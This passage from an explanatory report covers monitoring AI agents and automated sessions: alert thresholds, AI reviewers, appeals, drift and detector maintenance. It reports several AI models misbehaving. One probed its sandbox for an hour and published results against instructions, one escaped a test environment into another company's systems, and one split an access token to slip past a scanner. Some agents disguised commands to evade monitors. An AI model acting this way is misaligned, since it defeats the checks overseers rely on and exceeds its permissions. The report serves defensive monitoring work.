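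The thresholds assume that each response prevents the whole loss, which is optimistic for the milder responses. Checking all 210,000 automated sessions would cost harmless users £208,000 a day and prevent up to £1,000,000 of losses. If four in five attackers could pass the check, for example because they also controlled the victim's email, it would prevent only up to £200,000 of losses, less than the check would cost.

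The formula also compares each response only with doing nothing. To choose between two responses, the service should compare the extra loss that the harsher one prevents with the extra cost it imposes:

p > extra cost ÷ (extra loss prevented + extra cost)

Suppose the identity check prevents £400 of the £500 loss from an attack and a block prevents all of it. The block prevents £100 more but costs £49 more when the session is benign, so it is the better choice only when the probability of an attack is above 33 per cent. In the invented audit, 22 per cent of automated sessions with three failed logins were attacks. Blocking these sessions would be better than doing nothing, but the identity check would be better than either. Of the sessions that tried more than three usernames, 79 per cent were attacks, so blocking is the better choice for those. A ban makes sense only if it also prevents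 enough later attacks from the same account to justify its higher cost.

The loss also depends on what the agent is about to do. While an agent reads product pages, an attack might cost the shop £1, so a £1 check is worthwhile only if the session is more likely than not to be harmful. When the same agent tries to change the delivery address, the loss could be £500, and the check is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.2 per cent. It therefore makes sense to add checks at payments and account changes but not during browsing, even though the service has learned nothing new about the agent in between.

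More detailed logs improve later decisions but don't directly prevent losses, so the formula in this form doesn't apply to them. Elastic's analysts had to work out how the second tunnel was probably started because the records lacked the full command. Detailed logs also reduce harmless users' privacy somewhat, but a service can limit this by keeping the logs only briefly unless an alert follows.

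On the developer's Mac, the company could close the tunnels and disable the software that restarts them while it asks the developer for an explanation. If the developer set them up, this might waste an hour of work, and the company can easily reverse both changes. Erasing the laptop would be much more disruptive and would destroy evidence, so the company should wait to do that until it is considerably more likely that an intruder set up the tunnels.

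### Limiting an agent's permissions in advance

A service can also act before any alert to limit the possible loss. If an agent can spend at most £50 without fresh approval, b falls from £500 to £50. The threshold for an identity check then rises from 0.2 to 2 per cent, and the threshold for a block rises from 9.1 to 50 per cent. The service can leave many more doubtful sessions alone because wrongly ignoring a malicious one does less damage.

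Companies are starting to build such limits into products for managing agents. Radar Digital's *Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* describes controls, announced in October 2026, that can reduce an agent's permissions, block an operation or require a person's approval. A company could reduce a doubtful agent's permissions so that it can still read files but not send them anywhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise lists monitoring alongside sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can reach) and safeguards that block actions.

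Permission limits can fail, however. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public contest to train a small language model. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. Because a persistent agent may get past a limit that would stop one that tries only once, repeated attempts to get past a limit should raise an alert.

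### Acting at once or waiting

Waiting brings more evidence but gives an attacker more time. Suppose the example service gets 100 alerts, each for three failed logins, and 22 of them are attacks. Suppose also that blocking is its only response. Blocking all 100 immediately prevents £11,000 of losses and costs harmless users £3,900, a net benefit of £7,100.

Suppose instead that the service waits a minute, in which 70 of the 78 harmless agents log in successfully and none of the attackers do. It then blocks the remaining 30 sessions, which costs harmless users £400. If the attackers do 10 per cent of their damage in that minute, the block still prevents £9,900 of damage, and the net benefit rises to £9,500. If they do 40 per cent, the net benefit falls to £6,200, and the service should have acted at once. Waiting is the better choice if the attackers do less than about a third of their damage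 in that minute.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies stochastic dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions when the future is uncertain, to the general problem and derives the optimal time to wait after a signal before acting. Because this policy is often hard to put into practice, the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" policy that doesn't plan the whole sequence. In simulations the two behaved similarly, and the myopic policy did better than two common alternatives: m-strike policies, which act after a fixed number of signals, and a Bayes policy, which relies on the updated probability that a user is a hacker.

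The comparison comes from simulations of users and hackers, so the size of any advantage could differ with AI agents. But counting strikes is probably even less reliable with agents, because harmless agents that work for hours will also collect strikes.

In August 2026, OpenAI set time limits for handling suspicious behaviour in its own model tests, after one of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to it-daily, automated systems must alert human operators within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. If the operators don't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the activity is stopped. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation.

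The most important part of OpenAI's rule is that it interrupts research if no reviewer answers. Many review queues leave an activity running until someone decides to stop it, so a shortage of reviewers helps attackers. Interrupting is a sensible default for an internal test, where stopping wastes some computing time but an escape could harm other companies. On a shop's website, the same default would block customers whenever reviewers were too busy to answer.

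Suspicious activity can still run for up to an hour, about as long as the internal model took to find a way out of its sandbox. That delay may be acceptable for slow research tasks, but an agent with access to payments or customer data needs an automatic pause before the harmful step.

### AI reviewers that read the whole session

People can't read every session, so AI companies now have AI models read them from start to finish.

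In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9 per cent of the traffic from its internal coding agents this way. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

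The reviewer found agents that disguised commands to get them past monitors, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. Some agents tried to plant instructions for their own users. In one session, an automated script sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time, and the agent eventually replied with instructions to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming, and attributed most of the misbehaviour to models being too eager to complete their tasks.

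A later case shows why the reasoning is worth reading. OpenAI asked its long-running model to solve a problem, and the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that graded them. A scanner recognised an access token, a code that works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces and had its program join them again at the last moment. Programs often join pieces of text, so the actions alone might not have looked suspicious. But the model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

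OpenAI suspended use of the model after such incidents and built a monitor that judges whole sessions. It then reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model had connected to its user's other machines and tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason. A company with stricter rules about employees' data might rate that case as more severe.

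By October 2026 the system had several layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists in order:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.
2. An AI model that reviews the session.
3. An AI agent that investigates.
4. A further automated investigation.
5. A response by people.

The filter that needs fewer resources runs first, followed by a more demanding second rule. The probes examine every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces and pass on anything worrying, according to *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*. Monitoring still adds substantial overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts at about 20 per cent of computing power for OpenAI's new system. A company might accept that for its most capable models but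 not for a customer-service agent.

Most other organisations couldn't build this system even if they could afford it, a difference that *rogue ai agents* calls a "structural asymmetry". Only a company that holds a model's weights can read the model's internal activity, so customers of a closed model depend on its provider to monitor that activity. An employer can often have another AI model read its coding agents' commands and messages, but a website has no such transcript for the agents that visit it.

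Reading everything also leaves some questions open. A transcript of the session on the developer's Mac would help a great deal by showing what the user had asked for. But if an intruder had typed the request and called it maintenance of a personal dashboard, the transcript would make the session look benign. The operators behind the espionage campaign of September 2025 used a similar cover story. AI reviewers can also dismiss real attacks that a monitor has already found, as Gemini 4 did with 31 per cent of them in Canale's simulation.

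### How much the AI reviewers miss

OpenAI's critics ask why an AI model should be trusted to report on a copy of itself, since the reviewer might cover for the agent if models started to scheme. OpenAI's monitoring team agrees that it needs to watch for this and has several models, including older ones, review each session. The team argues that the most powerful models are the best reviewers for now, because the misbehaviour it sees comes from agents too intent on finishing a task. That seems right for catching today's failures, but it gives little assurance about a model that is good at hiding its aims.

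In March, OpenAI's main evidence about what the reviewer missed was that it had flagged everything employees had independently reported, and more. This is a weak test because employees report what they notice, and an agent that hid its actions from the reviewer would probably have hidden them from its user too. The monitoring team acknowledged that it still needed to test the reviewer against deliberate evasion and called this a high priority. July's rerun of past failures was a better test, although it involved few tasks and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour. OpenAI's October account adds simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitor.

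The 0.1 per cent of traffic that nobody monitored in March came mainly from custom and local setups, so it was not a random sample. Unusual behaviour may be more common in those setups.

A reviewer also can't be relied on to find a problem that nobody thought to describe in its instructions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one remedy, in which reasoning models study how users respond in real conversations. If a user objects that an agent has deleted the wrong files, the reviewer can work back to what went wrong without having a category for it. Because the method only finds mistakes that bother the user, it won't find an agent that is helping its user to rob somebody else.

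OpenAI's October account also discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide misbehavior. If a company trained a model to avoid whatever its reviewer flagged, the model might stop misbehaving, or it might only stop writing about it. Alerts would fall in both cases, but in the second the chain of thought would become useless as evidence.

### Appeals

When OpenAI's monitor pauses a long session, it alerts the user, who can review what the agent did and let it continue if the alarm was false. The decision is very quick because the user knows the task best.

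It works because OpenAI trusts the user, who is an employee, and suspects only the agent. If an attacker runs the agent, the question would go to the attacker. A shop should therefore send its question to a phone number or email address that was on the account before the suspicious session began. If the agent has been hijacked, its owner can give a useful answer, provided the message describes the action ("send a £900 laptop to this new address?") and doesn't repeat the agent's explanation.

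A service that blocks or bans users needs a person who can reverse those decisions. Suppose the example service's second rule blocks 3,200 sessions a day, half of them harmless, and that 30 per cent of the harmless users and 5 per cent of the attackers appeal. Reviewers then receive 480 appeals from harmless users and 80 from attackers. Harmless users appeal six times as often as attackers, so an appeal is modest evidence in the user's favour. But if reviewers began to accept appeals without checking them, attackers would appeal every time, and an appeal would lose that value. At 12 cases an hour each, about six analysts would need a full day to review the 560 appeals.

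Successful appeals also understate the number of mistakes. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, they would reverse 480 blocks, and the service might conclude that 85 per cent of its blocks were right when the true figure was 50 per cent. Some users won't know how to appeal, and others will shop elsewhere. An agent may also move on to another shop without telling its user about the block. A service can get a better estimate by contacting a random sample of the users it blocked. It should also give the agent a plain error message that includes a way to appeal, so that the agent can pass it on to the user.

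### Who bears the cost of false alarms

The decision rule gives the right answer only if c includes the harm to the user. A shop that blocks a harmless customer may lose £5 of profit, while the customer loses £50 in time and a missed delivery. If the shop counts only its own £5, its threshold for blocking falls from 9.1 to 1 per cent, and it will block many customers it should have let through.

A shop can also block too little. If a bank refunds most victims of fraud and the shop loses only £50 of the £500, a shop that weighed the customer's full cost wouldn't block until an attack was as likely as not. Whether a shop blocks too much or too little therefore depends partly on who pays for fraud, which contracts and consumer law determine.

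False alarms also affect the same people repeatedly. Someone who uses an agent from a small developer that doesn't sign its requests may face extra checks at every shop that treats unsigned agents as doubtful. Each shop records only its own £1 check, although the user goes through all of them. The average cost per session doesn't show this, so a service should also count how often its most affected harmless users are interrupted.

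OpenAI had a reason to notice the disruption its internal monitor caused, because the monitor interrupted OpenAI's own employees. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and then tuned it to interrupt them less. Customers of a website have much less influence over its monitor. An online shop could create similar pressure by charging the refunds and lost sales from wrong blocks to the team that sets its monitor's thresholds.

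## Keeping a monitor accurate as behaviour changes

A monitor whose thresholds are well chosen this month may be inaccurate next month, because users, attackers and the service all change. This drift takes four main forms.

| What changes | Possible case on the example service | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate | A new list of stolen passwords goes on sale, and attacks double | Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but precision rises |
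| Harmless behaviour | A popular new agent retries logins more often than older ones | The false-positive rate rises |
| Attacks | Attackers try two passwords in each session instead of 300 | Recall falls |
| The meaning of a feature | A redesigned login page records every expired session as a failed login | Recall and the false-positive rate can both change |

If only the base rate has changed, the operator can put the new rate into Bayes' rule and adjust the threshold. The other three forms of change require new measurements, because the old recall or false-positive rate no longer holds.

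Machine-learning researchers distinguish between label shift, which is a change in the base rate, covariate shift, which is a change in how common certain features are, and concept drift, which is a change in how those features relate to the class. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) note in *Transcending Transcend* that security researchers often call all three concept drift, and that it can be very hard to work out how much of a detector's error each one causes.

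### How spam and its filters changed

Spam filters have had to deal with drift for more than two decades. Fawcett (2003) objected in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that researchers treated spam as a fixed set of texts to classify. In one person's mail, the daily share of spam ranged from 32 to 90 per cent within a month. The share could also jump, as it did in 2002 when many unprotected mail servers came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China. Spammers sent so much mail through them that some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries.

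The content of spam changed too. Words such as "nigeria" became strong signs of spam only when a scam about Nigerian bank accounts spread. In April 2003 spammers advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, but the campaign soon faded and most of its distinctive words became less useful for identifying spam. Other words, such as "christmas", probably come back every year, so a filter that discards old evidence too quickly has to learn them again.

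Spammers also reacted to the filters by breaking up telltale words with stray punctuation or invisible code. Some filters then removed these insertions before analysing the text, and counted them as further evidence of spam because honest senders had no reason to use them.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between a spammer and the maker of a spam filter as a game. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added to it, so adding up to 20 harmless-looking words can be worthwhile. The filter's maker works out which changes would benefit the spammer and adjusts the filter to account for them.

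They tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once the simulated spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adjusted filter missed 93 and wrongly blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted filter missed 164.

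Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game between spammer and filter for many rounds. Once updated, the filter treated the words the spammer had added as suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then stopped treating those words as suspicious, and the spammer used them again. The filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. A monitor's operator should therefore keep testing for old attacks after they disappear from live traffic.

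The model assumes that each side fully knows the other's costs and methods, but real opponents do not. It also assumes that legitimate mail never changes in response to anything. That was a reasonable simplification for email in 2004, but it leaves out changes in harmless behaviour, which are the main cause of feature collapse.

### What AI-written mail did to filters

A similar problem has since arisen in email. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that a study by two universities and the security company Barracuda found that AI now generates more than 51 per cent of spam. AI generates only about 14 per cent of business email compromise messages, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier.

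KBI.Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI* explains that researchers measured how often their AI detector was wrong by using emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which they could safely assume people had written. Such a reference set becomes less representative every year as people's writing changes.

The study covered only unsolicited and malicious mail, so the 51 per cent figure is little help in judging whether AI writing is a sign of spam. The likelihood ratio would be about 2 if AI also wrote a quarter of legitimate mail, and about 1 if it wrote half.

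Attackers use AI to reduce the typos and bad grammar that used to help identify spam, according to *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025). *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which filters based on fixed features, such as keywords and sender reputation, did much worse on messages that a language model had rephrased.

But a filter trained on older attacks can still detect new ones. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector that uses several language models to represent an email's content. Although trained only on harmless mail and older phishing, it reached an F1 score of 91 per cent in a test with 333 AI-written phishing emails. This is probably because the new emails still had to ask the victim for something, however well they were written. The test set was small, and the result may not carry over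 to attacks that people write.

The history of spam is a good guide to how attackers will treat monitors for AI agents. They will drop any sign of malice that costs them little to drop. But the comparison fails in three ways:

- Spam is common, so changes in its base rate do less damage to precision. A filter with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate has a precision of 98 per cent when 32 per cent of mail is spam. With the example service's base rate of 0.2 per cent, it would be 15 per cent.
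- People who receive spam can report it within minutes, while a cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraudulent purchase.
- Legitimate email changes gradually as individuals change their habits, but a company can release an agent to millions of customers in a day. The telecoms company in Cequence's data saw new automated traffic the day after such a launch.

### Intrusion detectors outside the laboratory

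Some intrusion detectors, called anomaly detectors, learn what is normal and flag whatever departs from it, so they don't need examples of attacks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why companies rarely used them, although researchers had published many with good results.

They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. Errors also matter more in security, where each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, than in a bookshop's recommendations, where a wrong suggestion does little harm. Network traffic varies enormously even over short periods, and researchers had few realistic public data sets to test on. An unusual event is not necessarily an attack, so an analyst still has to work out what each alert means.

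Sommer and Paxson thought anomaly detection could be useful. They advised builders to target a narrow, well-understood kind of attack and to find out why a detector raises the alerts it does.

More recent detectors still have these problems. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors that record which programs start other programs, open files and make connections, and then look for unusual patterns. The data came from customers of two commercial security services. On one Windows computer, new file names, commands and network addresses appeared every day. After training on one day's activity, three of the five detectors had false-positive rates above 23 per cent during the following week, when no attack took place.

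The false alarms had three causes:

- Rare activity: a Windows program ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. Similar activity was in the training data, but it was too uncommon to look normal.
- New activity: the user downloaded many images during an online meeting, which had never happened before.
- Changed details: a familiar kind of activity involved a new file name, command or address.

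The false-positive rate stayed below 12 per cent for a fourth detector and below 1 per cent for a fifth, Orthrus. But Orthrus's rate was low because it raised very few alerts of any kind. In a separate test it found only one of 44 malicious items, so its low rate on the changing computer is not evidence that it handles change well.

Xiao and colleagues reduced one detector's false-positive rate from about 25 to about 10 per cent by grouping similar programs and treating frequent ones as harmless. Analysts could also check one program from each group, which cut their work by two-thirds. Grouping makes sense for agents that do the same thing thousands of times, but frequency is weak evidence of harmlessness. In a real attack that Xiao and colleagues also studied, the same detector raised more than 27,000 correct alerts about 112 different malicious programs and other items, so a rule that dismissed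 anything frequent could have missed much of the attack.

The comparison with AI agents holds for the kind of change, since a coding agent also produces new files and commands in nearly every session. It holds less well for how the change spreads, because customers of a single agent product run much the same software. A security company that has examined the agent once can use what it learned on thousands of machines, but a faulty rule can also raise false alarms on all of them on the same day.

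### Detectors that can abstain

A detector doesn't have to label every case as harmful or harmless. It can abstain when a case looks too unlike its training data, and leave the decision to a person or another system. Transcend, a method for doing this, works in four steps:

1. The detector gives a new case a provisional label, such as "harmless".
2. Transcend measures how unusual the case is for that label, for example by its distance from typical harmless cases.
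3. It calculates the share of known cases with that label that are at least as unusual. Statisticians call this a p-value.
4. If the p-value is below a threshold set in advance, the detector abstains.

For example, if the detector calls a new session harmless but only three of 1,000 confirmed harmless sessions are as unusual, the p-value is 0.003 and the detector would probably abstain.

Barbero and colleagues built faster versions of Transcend and tested them on about 259,000 Android apps from five years. They trained a malware detector on the first year's apps and tested it on the other four. Without abstaining, the detector was worse than random guessing within a year, and its F1 score over the four years was 0.44 to 0.48, depending on the version. When it abstained using Transcend, its score on the remaining cases was 0.76 to 0.95. Abstaining based on the detector's own probabilities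 worked much less well, with scores of 0.39 to 0.53, because a detector can assign a high probability to its answer even for a kind of app that was not in its training data.

The higher scores exclude the hardest cases, which somebody still has to examine. There were about 26 of these a day, and one estimate is that an average company can label 80. In two of the three versions, the detector would have missed all the malware among the cases it set aside. But the F1 score ignores harmless apps that the detector labels correctly, so it doesn't measure how many of those were also set aside for review.

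In that experiment, the malware changed while harmless apps stayed fairly stable, so an unfamiliar app was often malicious. With AI agents, unfamiliar sessions may come mostly from a new product. If a new agent brings the example service 8,400 harmless sessions a day and the monitor abstains on all of them, reading them at 12 an hour would take about 88 analysts. The service should instead review a sample and use what it learns to judge the rest.

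Abstaining also won't catch an attacker who imitates a familiar agent, because the session looks normal. Abstaining works best as a warning that the monitor no longer recognises part of its traffic. Barbero and colleagues suggest milder responses for doubtful cases, such as a CAPTCHA for an account that might be fake. For an agent, approval from the account's owner would be a better check, since solving a CAPTCHA suggests only that a person is present.

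### Estimating the base rate from alerts

An operator would like to know whether attacks are becoming more common without having to label thousands of sessions. Alerts come from harmful sessions that the monitor catches and harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

alert rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (alert rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

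Suppose the example service applies a broad rule to its 210,000 automated sessions. In tests, the rule had a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. It now flags 2.8 per cent of sessions, so the estimated base rate is (2.8 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or about 1 per cent.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes this as the standard method and proposes an alternative that uses the monitor's scores instead of its yes-or-no alerts. The alternative starts with the base rate in the training data and calculates how likely each new session is to be harmful. The average of those probabilities becomes the new base rate, and the calculation repeats until the rate stops changing.

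They tested both methods on artificial data with a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10 per cent of the new data, the standard method estimated its share at 18.1 per cent on average and the alternative at 14.7 per cent. Errors of that size would make either method useless for a base rate of 1 per cent. On the example service, the estimate also requires a very accurate false-positive rate for the broad rule. If the true rate were 2.1 per cent, the estimate would be about 270 attacks a day too high.

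Now suppose that there are no attacks at all, but that a new harmless agent accounts for 4 per cent of automated sessions. The rule wrongly flags 22 per cent of the new agent's sessions and still flags 2 per cent of the others. The overall false-positive rate is then:

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 22% = 2.8%

The formula still uses the old rate of 2 per cent, so it gives the same answer as before.

| | About 1% of sessions harmful | New harmless agent, no attacks |
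|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions a day | 2,154 | 0 |
| Correct alerts | 1,723 | 0 |
| False alarms | 4,157 | 5,880 |
| Alert rate | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Estimated base rate | 1.03% | 1.03% |

The formula assumes that the proportions of harmful and harmless sessions may change, but that each group as a whole looks the same as it did in testing. Saerens and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with pneumonia. An outbreak changes how many patients have the disease but need not change what it looks like on an X-ray. They point out that estimating the new rate is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

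The assumption can hold for diseases, but it fails for agents when a new one behaves differently from older ones, because harmless sessions as a group then change. Collecting more unlabelled traffic wouldn't help. Lipton and colleagues also offer a statistical test for whether the base rate has moved, which checks whether the monitor's outputs have changed. Here the outputs would have changed because of the new agent, but the test would wrongly indicate a change in the rate of attacks, and more traffic would make that result look more certain.

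Some methods need weaker assumptions. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) notes that the repeated calculation also finds the right base rate when both groups change, provided that the likelihood ratio between them stays the same for every observation. Feature collapse changes the likelihood ratios, so it breaks this condition too. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses whose proportions can change. That could work when an existing agent becomes more popular, but not for an agent that didn't exist during training, because it has no subclass.

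### How a labelled sample settles the question

Reviewers can tell the two situations apart by reading a few alerts. If about 1 per cent of sessions are harmful, 29 per cent of the alerts are correct, and a random sample of 20 alerts has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing no attacks. A reviewer who reads 12 alerts an hour can read 20 in less than two hours.

The answer will often lie in between. If six of 100 randomly chosen alerts are attacks, about 353 of the day's 5,880 alerts are correct. Dividing 353 by the recall of 80 per cent gives about 441 attacks a day, though with a sample of only 100 alerts, the true number could plausibly be from 160 to 930.

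Sorting the alerts by agent product would also show that the new agent caused the rise. Reviewers would still need to read some of its alerts, because attackers might have started using it.

The service can't detect a fall in recall by sampling alerts. If attackers changed their methods and recall dropped from 80 to 40 per cent, the formula's estimate of the number of attacks would halve, even if the true number had not changed. To notice the error, the service has to either plant attacks or review some of the sessions that the monitor did not flag.

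### When a baseline absorbs an attack

Many monitors keep a baseline, a record of what is normal for a user, account or machine. They update it continuously so that harmless changes stop causing alarms. But an attack that grows slowly enough can become part of the baseline.

Suppose a monitor counts the customer records that each account downloads in a day and updates the baseline every evening:

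new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's count

Suppose a monitor raises an alert when the number of records an account downloads in a day is more than 1.5 times its baseline. An attacker takes over an account that normally downloads 100 records a day and increases the number by 4 per cent each day. The baseline rises too, so the daily count never exceeds 1.4 times the baseline. After 60 days the attacker is downloading more than 1,000 records a day and has not caused an alert.

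If the count grows by a fraction g each day and the baseline moves a fraction a of the way towards it, the ratio of count to baseline approaches 1 + g/a. This monitor therefore raises no alarm at steady growth of up to 5 per cent a day. Doubling the update speed, with a at 0.2, would raise that limit to 10 per cent. Faster updating ends alarms about harmless changes sooner, but it also lets a patient attacker increase the count faster without triggering an alarm.

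The service can limit this by also comparing each account with a reviewed, frozen baseline from several months earlier. The attacker's downloads would stand out as ten times the old level, but so would those of a customer who had started using an agent. A large difference should therefore lead to a review, not an automatic block.

The baseline may also include an attack from the start. Xiao and colleagues tested five detectors on a computer where an attacker was already stealing information before anyone installed a detector, so the training data included the attack. Four of the detectors did about as well as guessing, with AUROC scores between 0.42 and 0.54. The fifth, Nodlink, scored 0.94 because the attacker's programs were still rare compared with everything else on the machine.

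Training on clean data from a test machine did not solve the problem. Nodlink's score fell to 0.55, probably because the test machine lacked the user's ordinary activity, which then looked suspicious. A representative baseline with a little contamination can therefore be better than a clean one from another machine. These results come from a single computer, and Nodlink too might have missed an attack that made up more of that computer's activity.

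Some attacks differ too little from past behaviour for a baseline to reveal them. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) uses 75 constructed login scenarios, some deliberately borderline. A statistical detector that looks for departures from past behaviour missed 74.5 per cent of the anomalous scenarios, while a small language model that read a description of each scenario missed 11.8 per cent. The model had an advantage because it was told which behavioural cues to consider, but the result still supports using a check that doesn't depend on the baseline.

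Monitors that retrain on their own decisions can learn to accept attacks in a similar way. If a monitor labels an attack as harmless and then trains on that label, it becomes more likely to miss the next one. Labelling is expensive, so some detectors retrain themselves without human help. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that does this when it detects that it may be getting worse. Barbero and colleagues tested another detector, DroidEvolver, which labels new apps itself and learns from those labels. It held up fairly well for most of two years, then deteriorated in the last four months as it learned from its own mistakes.

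### A maintenance routine

These problems call for regular work, which the service can organise as five tasks:

1. Refresh the reference set of harmless agents.
2. Watch for shifts in the monitor's scores.
3. Plant attacks.
4. Review exceptions.
5. Retrain with labels that have had time to arrive.

The service should add to the reference set every month and whenever a major agent launches. Its staff can run a new agent on ordinary tasks on the day it comes out. In the earlier case, 100 test sessions with the new agent would have set off about 22 alerts, which would have explained the rise in the alert rate almost at once. Older versions of the set are worth keeping unchanged as baselines.

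An alarm for shifts in scores should compare each day's scores with those from the reference period, separately for each agent product where possible. It should take into account the size of a change as well as its statistical significance. With 210,000 sessions a day, a rise in the alert rate from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent is statistically significant but may not matter. The alarm shows only that something has changed, so it is mainly useful for deciding when and where to draw a labelled sample for review.

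Planted attacks show whether a monitor's recall is falling. Their designers should add new methods as they appear in real incidents, because a monitor that still catches every older attack can miss newer ones. They should also keep the old methods, since attackers may return to them.

When a harmless agent keeps setting off a rule, the service may add an exception, which should be as narrow as possible. Suppose the rule flags three failed logins, and the agent often sets it off by trying old passwords the customer has saved. The exception could cover only sessions with the agent's valid signature, allow up to four failures on a single account, and expire after 60 days unless somebody renews it. Exempting the whole platform would be easier but would also exempt any attackers who use it.

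If only the base rate has changed, a new threshold is enough and the monitor doesn't need retraining. When retraining is necessary, recent sessions are the most relevant but have the worst labels. Suppose victims eventually report half of all attacks, and a fifth of those reports arrive within a week and nine-tenths within 90 days. If the service trained on last week's sessions and treated everything unreported as harmless, it would mislabel 90 per cent of the attacks. If it waited 90 days, it would still mislabel 55 per cent. Waiting therefore helps, but the service should also take its harmless examples only from sessions that somebody has confirmed are harmless.

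Pendlebury and colleagues' rule is that attacks and harmless sessions should come from the same period. Combining old attacks, whose labels are now available, with new harmless sessions from the reference set would break this rule. The service can instead match each old attack with confirmed harmless sessions from the same month, and add recent attacks that reviewers have confirmed by hand. Before the retrained monitor takes over, it should run alongside the old one on live traffic for a week or two, without blocking anyone, while reviewers read a sample of the sessions on which the two disagree.
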